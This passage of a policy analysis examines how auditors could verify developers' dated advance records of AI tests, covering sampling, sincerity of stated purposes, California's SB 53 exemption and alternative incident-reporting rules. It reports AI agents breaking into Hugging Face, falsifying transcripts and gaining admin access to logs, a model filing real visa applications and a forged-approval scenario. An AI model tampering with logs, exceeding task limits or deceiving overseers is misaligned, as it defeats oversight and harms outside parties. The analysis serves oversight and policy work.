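The public list includes only the runs that the developer entered. The auditor therefore has to select runs from a list that the testing team doesn't write, such as the scheduling software's log of every job, and look up each one on the public list.

Suppose the log contains N runs, of which k have no record, and the auditor picks n of them at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these, C(N − k, n) contain none of the runs that lack a record. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

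1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

The results for a developer with 2,000 runs are:

| Runs without a record | Sample of 150 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 96% |
| 5 | 32% | 56% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 15% |

An auditor who checks a few hundred runs will probably notice if records are often missing, but could easily miss an isolated omission. If the auditor checks 150 of 2,000 runs and finds a record for each, there could still be unrecorded runs, though probably fewer than about 40, since a sample of that size would include at least one of 40 about 96% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a single unrecorded run, the auditor would have to check 1,900 runs.

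The formula assumes that the auditor picks individual runs. Picking a few whole tests and examining every run in them would be more convenient, but it can be much less effective. Suppose the 2,000 runs belong to 50 tests of 40 runs each, and the 20 unrecorded runs all belong to one test. An auditor who picks four tests at random will examine 160 runs but have only an 8% chance of picking the test with the unrecorded runs. The developer should hand over the full list of runs before the auditor draws the sample, so that nobody can alter the records of the chosen runs or leave problematic runs off the list.

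An auditor can look up a run in minutes, so checking a sample of 300 is practical. Comparing a run with its record in detail takes longer. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to compare each clinical trial with its plan, so an auditor might do the full comparison for about 30 of the 300.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how sampling can reveal that evidence is missing. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 agent transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set covered roughly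 30% of agent activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

A sensible search had missed most of the activity, and nobody could have known this from the transcripts alone. The message board revealed the gap because it was a separate source. METR doesn't suggest that OpenAI withheld anything on purpose.

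Spending records could be another separate source. If a team's approved budget paid for 30,000 hours of chip time and its logged runs account for 22,000, the team has 8,000 hours to explain. This check works better for large jobs than for small ones. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, tracking all of a company's computing is technically difficult. At the third level of scrutiny, it could reveal undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Detecting relatively small hidden jobs would require the fourth level, which the paper describes as infeasible today. A six-hour hacking test uses far less computing than a training run, so an unrecorded test could easily go unnoticed among a company's ordinary expenses.

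Duplicate records are easier to find, because the extra ones will belong to runs the developer listed and then cancelled. Tests break, so a few cancelled runs are normal, but the auditor should open their records and compare them. Nine cancelled runs with the same prompts and machines but nine different target behaviours would be very hard to explain innocently.

### Why auditors must also follow events

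The run that lacks a record may be the one that matters most, because a developer has little reason to hide a missing record if nothing happened in the run, but may have a strong reason if the model deceived its staff. If one run in 2,000 lacks a record, an auditor who samples 150 runs has only a 7.5% chance of finding it. If the developer leaves out one run every quarter and the auditor checks 150 of 2,000 new runs each time, the chance of catching at least one in a year is still only about 27%.

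An audit should also follow every event that might be reportable, including those the developer has classified as elicited. If the developer showed the auditor only the events it considered spontaneous, nobody would check the classifications that let it avoid a report.

The auditor could start from the alerts produced by the developer's monitoring software. If 60 of the 2,000 runs set off an alert for deception or for interference with controls, the auditor could check all 60 and a random sample of the other 1,940. The sample would still be necessary because the software may miss things, and somebody may have switched off an alert.

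### Was the stated purpose sincere?

Auditors can infer what testers intended from the evidence a real test usually leaves before it runs. Somebody asks for a budget and explains why, engineers discuss how to make the scenario convincing, and someone writes software to score the target behaviour. Suppose Larkfield's record for a test lists tampering with logs as the target, but the budget request mentions only programming speed, no staff message refers to tampering, and nobody built a way to detect it. In that case, Larkfield probably added the target as a precaution.

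An auditor should give more weight to messages written before the run than to those written after it, because the earlier writers didn't yet know which answer would be convenient. But the auditor shouldn't infer the test's purpose from a single message. If an engineer jokes before a coding test that the model will probably lie about its progress, the engineer is predicting a result, which doesn't change what the test is for.

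The auditor should interview team members separately and ask what the test was for before showing them the record. Honest colleagues will usually describe the same purpose in different words and disagree about some details. If nobody on the team remembers the target behaviour, or if everyone recites the record's exact phrase, the auditor should look further. Interviews also give uneasy employees a chance to speak. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who reveal that a company has withheld information.

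A developer could pass the first three checks and still fail this one by relabelling ordinary use as testing. Suppose Larkfield's product team wants Heron 3 to repair some billing software. Before the work starts, the team seals a record describing the job as "an evaluation of honesty about failed checks in realistic office work". The model then hides a failed check from its supervisors. The record has a valid date, the run matches it and the public list includes it. But an auditor could detect the relabelling because the company relied on the work and ignored the supposed test. The product team paid for the run, engineers put the repaired software into service, and nobody scored the model's honesty until after it had lied. Even if the record calls the job a test, it was ordinary use if Larkfield would have given the model the same job without one.

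Some real tests take place inside ordinary work. A safety team might plant a fake password in a live project to see whether the model steals it. The auditor should then be able to find the fake password, the person who planted it and a plan for scoring the result. The record would cover what the model does with that password, but not the rest of the project.

When the evidence conflicts or there is too little of it, the auditor should report that it could not confirm the purpose, because a yes or no would be a guess about other people's intentions. The rule for unclear records should then decide the case.

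### How much would the auditor need to see?

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit, each of which requires more access than the one before. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access useful for checking advance records | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The models, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
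| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of testing logs, records of computing use, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

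An auditor with first-level access could confirm the timestamps but would have to take the company's word for nearly everything else. Fortune (2026) compares this level to the outside testing that AI companies already use. Second-level access would let an auditor compare runs with records and interview the testers. However, the sampling calculation needs a complete list of runs, and an auditor who sees only samples of logs can't be sure of having one. To check the records properly, an auditor would therefore need some third-level access, at least to the scheduling logs and to messages about the tests.

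The proposal recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its cost estimates are for audits that also cover security, safeguards and management. An audit of the advance records alone should be much cheaper, especially if the developer's software already links each run to its record.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting sensitive material in the logs by having auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide. Here, that would mean treating the run as unrecorded.

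Under the proposal, auditors would also document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to repeat the work, and would preferably preregister their evaluations. An auditor of advance records could follow the same advice by fixing the sample size and selection method before seeing any results. That would prevent it from quietly drawing a second sample if the first embarrassed its client.

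The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, published a report on how its member firms use outside assessors. The report treats these assessments as a complement to internal safety work. It does not cover broader auditing or legal compliance checks, so it offers little help with verifying records.

### What OpenAI let METR examine

METR and Redwood Research had far less than third-level access when they investigated the intrusion. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though they had planned for two days. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data from its staff. They also couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI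 said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether the company had investigated and responded properly. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated at the front that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

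These terms allowed a detailed study of what the agents did, but not an audit of advance records. The investigators did ask about the prompts and instructions, as an auditor would need to do when comparing a run with its record. But they had no mandate to establish what staff had planned before the test, or to look for other tests that lacked a plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, made a related criticism to Mission Local, saying that the investigators had done a good job but that the report left open what OpenAI knew and when.

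OpenAI was more forthcoming than the written terms suggest. It invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them question nine of its researchers. California's SB 53 required none of this. But a company with something to hide could have used the same terms to keep investigators away from it and declined to extend the visit.

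Negotiating access after an event also takes time. The two sides reached their agreement on July 29, 16 days after the attack ended. An auditor with a standing contract could have started copying logs as soon as OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to call the developer's stated purpose insincere. METR is unusually open about this pressure. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it analysed the data using free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also says that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

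The investigators also depended on the free models themselves. Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. An auditor checking thousands of runs will probably need AI help too. The auditor should use a model from a different developer where possible and have people read a random selection of the same logs.

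*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter financial rules, under which an auditor's pay should never depend on its findings and a lead auditor should own no shares in the company. But even an auditor on a fixed fee may fear losing the next contract, and letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. The paper therefore recommends that the field move away from direct payment by the audited company, and it makes this a requirement at the third level. AEF-1, which it describes as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers but doesn't remove the dependence.

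Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. AI auditors would find it difficult to stay under that limit because there are so few large developers. There are also few experts, and they change employers often. Three contributors to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves aren't improper, but they show why *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a waiting period before people who leave a developer can audit it, while allowing recent employees to give narrow technical help instead of leading the audit.

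The question is becoming urgent because six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. That is a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In the United States, a public board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses a similar body for AI.

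If the timestamps and list of runs in advance records are public, anyone can easily repeat part of an auditor's work. Judgements about sincerity are much harder to repeat, so it would make sense to give those cases to a second auditor that the developer did not choose.

### Keeping records and logs out of the model's reach

All four checks assume that the evidence is genuine, but AI agents might alter it, as might a developer's staff. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although editing the log files they could reach did not change the copies stored elsewhere. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that its graders' and monitors' logs were unchanged, unless the two concern different logs.

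The message board data had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. An auditor would find it much harder to decide whether a model had deceived its developer if the model had been able to rewrite the evidence.

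Developers must store advance records and logs where the models under test cannot alter them. This is fairly easy for the records, since an outside party can date them and hold a copy. The model should not be able to read the records either.

Logs need more care because they grow while the model is working. Moving a finished log to safe storage protects it from later editing, but not from false entries made during the run. The recording software should therefore run on a machine that the model can't control, and send each entry immediately to storage that accepts additions but no changes. When the run ends, the developer can put a hash of the complete log on the public list beside the hash of the record. At least one other system, such as the network equipment, should keep a separate log for comparison.

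An auditor should test these arrangements before relying on any of the logs. The auditor could ask which accounts can write to or delete from the storage, and whether a model has ever had the password to one of them. The auditor could also try to change an old entry using only the access the model had during the test. If this succeeds, the auditor should treat the logs from that test as unreliable and look for evidence on systems the model could not reach.

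## Should developers be required to keep such records?

As long as the law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, a developer should have to produce a record written before the test to claim the exemption. A developer that runs a test with safeguards switched off should have to write such a record whether or not it claims the exemption. Requiring reports of significant events regardless of the test's purpose would be better still, and records would remain useful under that rule.

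Either duty would be new. No law, official code or published company policy in force in December 2026 appears to make an event's status depend on a document written before the test. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws have no such condition.

The closest official text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It advises developers to tell AI agents the scope and limits of each task, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and set criteria and severity scores for incidents beforehand. A developer that followed all this advice would have written down much of what an advance record needs about limits, but not which behaviour the testers hoped to provoke.

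The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Before releasing each of their most capable models, companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report that describes their evaluations. They can write that description after seeing the results.

### Why leave it to the law?

A careful developer gains little from keeping records voluntarily, because it can claim the exemption without them and a record might later show that it broke its own limits. A developer that expects awkward results has even less reason to keep them. Medical researchers, similarly, mostly did not register their trials until journals required it for publication.

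Memory is also a poor substitute for a written record when a company discovers an event late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. By then, anyone asked what the model was supposed to be doing would have had to think back more than two months.

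In another case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and nobody seems to have suggested that it designed the test to produce false applications. But a less forthcoming company could have described such a test, months later, as a study of what models do when their tools fail.

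### What a duty might cost

AI companies already complain that safety measures slow them down. OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Writing a one-page record takes far less time and money than rebuilding a sandbox. The delays from amending it for every small correction would be more irritating, but software could handle most of that by automatically saving the settings and requesting a timestamp.

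Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new duties can protect established companies by burdening smaller ones. He was talking about monitoring during development, which needs staff and computing power. His argument is weaker against a requirement to write a short document, and SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

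A duty to keep such records could do more damage to exploratory testing. Testers can add targets as they go, but the first discovery of each kind of deception may still be reportable, so a company that wants to avoid filing reports could stop looking. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. A law could also require a minimum amount of exploratory testing. Neither measure would completely remove the incentive to stop looking, but that incentive already exists under SB 53, which doesn't clearly exempt open-ended searches.

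Once a record has legal consequences, a company's lawyers will want to edit it. They may widen the target behaviour so that more events are exempt, which a rule can counter by treating vague or sweeping targets as missing. They may also want to delete candid entries. Hoefer points out that a frank incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. An advance record could do the same. If a developer wrote in it that the model might look for answers outside the sandbox, and the model then did so, a victim's lawyer would quote that line in court.

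This is probably the most serious objection, because testers should write down exactly these worries. One remedy is a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends trying safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. For advance records, the law could provide that listing a risk is not an admission of fault. But it should not keep the records from people whom a test has harmed, because a company in Hugging Face's position has a good claim to know whether the developer ignored its own stopping rule.

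A tidy record could also make officials too confident that an event was harmless. A label such as "elicited, record verified" only means that the testers were looking for the event. The blackmail experiment would get that label, and its result is still worrying. A report form could reduce the confusion by having separate questions for risk and elicitation status, with risk first.

Finally, people sometimes forget paperwork, and a fine on SB 53's scale would be far out of proportion to a missing signature on a test in which nothing went wrong. Losing the exemption would be penalty enough for an honest mistake. Fines should be reserved for developers that backdate a record, falsify one or hide a run. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction in its ban on misleading statements, which excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

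### Reporting significant events whatever the test was for

All these difficulties arise because the purpose of a test decides whether an event is exempt. The main alternative is to stop asking about purpose. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks. They suggest three grounds for reporting:

- the event was unexpected;
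- it revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking;
- it exposed a failure of safety or security.

Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The proposal doesn't explicitly mention dropping the exemption for evaluations, but the exemption would make little sense under such a rule, since a test that worked as designed can still produce a startling result.

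The three federal agencies have also moved away from using a test's purpose to define incidents. They define a "control incident" as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's means of oversight or the limits the operator set on the task. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. The definition covers actions during evaluations and does not exempt behaviour that testers wanted to provoke.

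It matters here whether testers instructed a behavior or only provoked it. The escape in the Mythos test was instructed, because the simulated user asked for it. The blackmail in the blackmail experiment was elicited but uninstructed, because nobody asked for it. Even so, it would be a control incident only if it compromised a real limit on the task or a real means of oversight. The federal question is much easier to answer from evidence, because the prompts contain the instructions but not the testers' intentions.

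OpenAI proposed another definition in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed a broader California bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Its request came eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

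OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It would define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

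SB 53's reporting duty already extends to unreleased models, since its form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The new kind of incident would be the more important change for reporting, as it does not depend on deception, proven harm or the purpose of the test. But OpenAI's definition of it leaves out a great deal, including a case where a model forged its own developer's approval and never touched another company's systems.

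Four events show how far the rules differ. The visa applications and the Hugging Face intrusion are real, and the others are invented.

| Event | SB 53 now | Federal control incident | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test tempts a model to tamper with the real log of its activity, and it does | Exempt | Yes, if significant, because nobody told it to | No | Only if the result is informative |
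| A model files real visa applications when a practice form fails | Apparently not, since it did not deceive its developer | Probably | Probably not, since it used a public form | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a blackmail test, a model forges a real order to switch off the run recorder | Depends on catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes |

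The purpose of the test determines the answer only under SB 53, and only for the first event. A state that adopted any of the other approaches could avoid most arguments about what "designed to elicit" means.

People would still argue about other words. The federal agencies' definition depends on whether an action was "significant". Under Arnold and Llerena's approach, somebody has to judge whether an event is informative, and the developer would normally judge first. A company that now persuades itself that a test was always about tampering could instead persuade itself that the tampering was unsurprising. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency specify which events count and revise the list. They expect some types of event to become less important to report once researchers understand them well.

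The volume of reports would also be a problem. Researchers deliberately set models thousands of impossible tasks, and the models often cheat. Reporting each case individually would make the few that matter hard to find. A sensible compromise would be to report spontaneous or harmful events promptly and summarise elicited ones every few months. Large developers could include the elicited events in the summaries of internal risk that they already send California, normally every three months.

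### Would records still be useful under that rule?

Such records would help, because nobody can tell whether a result was unexpected without knowing what the testers expected. If Larkfield's testers record a prediction that Heron 3 will take over one or two practice machines in a hacking test, and the model takes over all four in ten minutes, the record shows that the result was unexpected. The federal definition also requires somebody to establish whether an agent broke the limits of its task, and the record's list of permitted systems would show that. The prompts in the record would show what the agent was told to do.

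Records would also help officials decide which reports to read first. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. They name how to sort that information as one of the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. An official with forty reports of deception could quickly set aside those in which the model did roughly what the record described, and start with the others.

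The federal agencies and GovAI want the authorities to hear about near-misses as well as incidents. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A record makes near-misses easier to recognise because it puts the test's limits in writing. For example, if an agent tries to reach a forbidden address and fails, the record shows that it crossed a limit even though it did no harm.

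Developers would probably write better records under this rule, too. Defining the target behaviour broadly would no longer exempt anything, so lawyers would have less reason to do it. Developers would still be somewhat tempted to predict everything, so that nothing counted as unexpected. But a developer that claimed to have expected a break-in at another company would have to explain why it ran the test.

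### Ways of creating the duty

The most direct route is to amend SB 53. Adding one sentence would make most of the needed change: "An evaluation is designed to elicit a behavior only if, before it began, the developer fixed a dated record describing that behavior." The legislature would also need to say how long developers must keep the records. Five years seems reasonable, since SB 53 already requires them to keep the unredacted text of published documents for that long.

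Changing the law has some political support. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the broader 2024 version, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). On November 18, Newsom recommended that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

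Even so, an amendment could take a while to come into force. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from 2028. An urgency clause can bring the date forward but needs a two-thirds vote. The federal government may also challenge the state's AI laws in court.

California's emergency services office can't create a duty to keep such records on its own. The full text in AGORA shows that the only regulations SB 53 expressly lets the office adopt are ones that accept federal rules in place of the state's own. The federal rule must have reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, and breaks state law if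 it makes that choice but doesn't comply.

The federal rule can be a guidance document, so the office could in theory consider the October practices. If it accepted them, developers that chose to follow them would use a definition that has no exemption for tests designed to elicit deception. But the practices don't look equivalent to SB 53, because their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directs, whereas SB 53 also covers a person who steals a model's weights and causes an injury.

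The office could perhaps make a smaller change by having developers state on the reporting form whether the event happened during a test and whether a dated record exists. SB 53 lists four items that the form must include but does not forbid others. This change would improve the reports that developers file, but it wouldn't reveal the events they consider exempt. The yearly review that SB 53 requires won't necessarily help either, because the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but need not reconsider the definition of "critical safety incident".

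SB 53 already forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If a company announced that a dangerous deception had been part of a planned test, and its budget requests and messages showed otherwise, the attorney general might have a case. However, the ban doesn't apply to a company that classifies an event privately and makes no statement about it. The good-faith exception would also protect a team that sincerely misremembers what its test was for. A developer that had contradicted its own dated record would find that exception much harder to claim, so the ban would work better alongside a duty to keep such records than in place of one.

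The quickest way to require such records is through companies' own safety frameworks. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework, which must include how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company could therefore bind itself this month by adding a promise to record the purpose of any test meant to elicit deception before running it, and to treat deception without such a record as spontaneous.

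A company could drop that promise at any time, because a developer may change its framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that made the promise would also risk penalties that competitors who hadn't made it would avoid. As Americans for Responsible Innovation observes, enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

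In Europe, the code of practice could include advance records as part of good testing, and the AI Office would be well placed to read them because it already receives reports on the models. But the records would not determine whether an incident is reportable, since the EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. But the EU doesn't require an outside investigation of such incidents or make developers routinely share lessons with one another, so the official who received a record might not pass it on.

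The White House accord would put someone inside the companies to check the records. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a self-regulatory approach centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. Stan reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

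Those January standards are a good opportunity to include advance records, which the auditors could then start checking within months, long before a new California law took effect. But a company that ignored the standard would face embarrassment and no fine, and the accord doesn't change what SB 53 exempts. Moses explains that neither of California's new laws on auditors obliges a developer to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

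These routes work best together. Companies could add the promise to their frameworks now, the auditors could check during 2027 whether companies are keeping it, and the legislature could then make whatever proves workable a condition of the exemption.

### How many tests should the duty cover?

Developers could be required to record the purpose of every evaluation, or only of tests run with safeguards off, such as OpenAI's hacking test. The narrower requirement is attractive because those tests can do the most damage. Switching off a safeguard is also a deliberate step, so developers could not easily overlook the need for a record.

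But many tests for deception leave the ordinary safeguards on, because the testers want to know how the model will behave for customers. Suppose Larkfield runs 500 tests a year. It designs 60 to provoke deception and runs 80 with safeguards off, and 20 are in both groups. The table compares the lighter duty with three other rules.

| Rule | Records a year | Coding test in which the model unexpectedly tampers with a log | Blackmail test with safeguards on | Hacking test with safeguards off |
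|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record for every test | 500 | The record shows that tampering was not the target | The record supports the exemption | Limits and stopping rule are on file |
| A record only when safeguards are off | 80 | No record; people can still argue about the purpose | No record; people can still argue about the purpose | Limits and stopping rule are on file |
| A record only to claim the exemption | 60 | No record, so the tampering is spontaneous | The record supports the exemption | Usually no limits on file |
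| A record to claim the exemption, and whenever safeguards are off | 120 | No record, so the tampering is spontaneous | The record supports the exemption | Limits and stopping rule are on file |

The last rule gives nearly the same results as the full duty with about a quarter of the records. At two hours per record, Larkfield would spend 240 hours a year on records instead of 1,000. The rule works because Larkfield can't claim that its coding test was about tampering unless a record supports the claim.

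The full duty would still let auditors check every run in the same way and give officials a written expectation to compare with any surprise. If a state began to require reports of unexpected events regardless of the test's purpose, those expectations would matter more, and a wider duty might be worth the extra work.

"Safeguards off" would need a careful definition. A developer could leave one weak filter running and claim that the safeguards were on. A research model may never have had the usual filters, so nobody switched them off. The duty should therefore apply whenever a model that can run code or reach a network lacks at least one of the safeguards that the developer uses for its customers. That would have covered both models that broke into Hugging Face.
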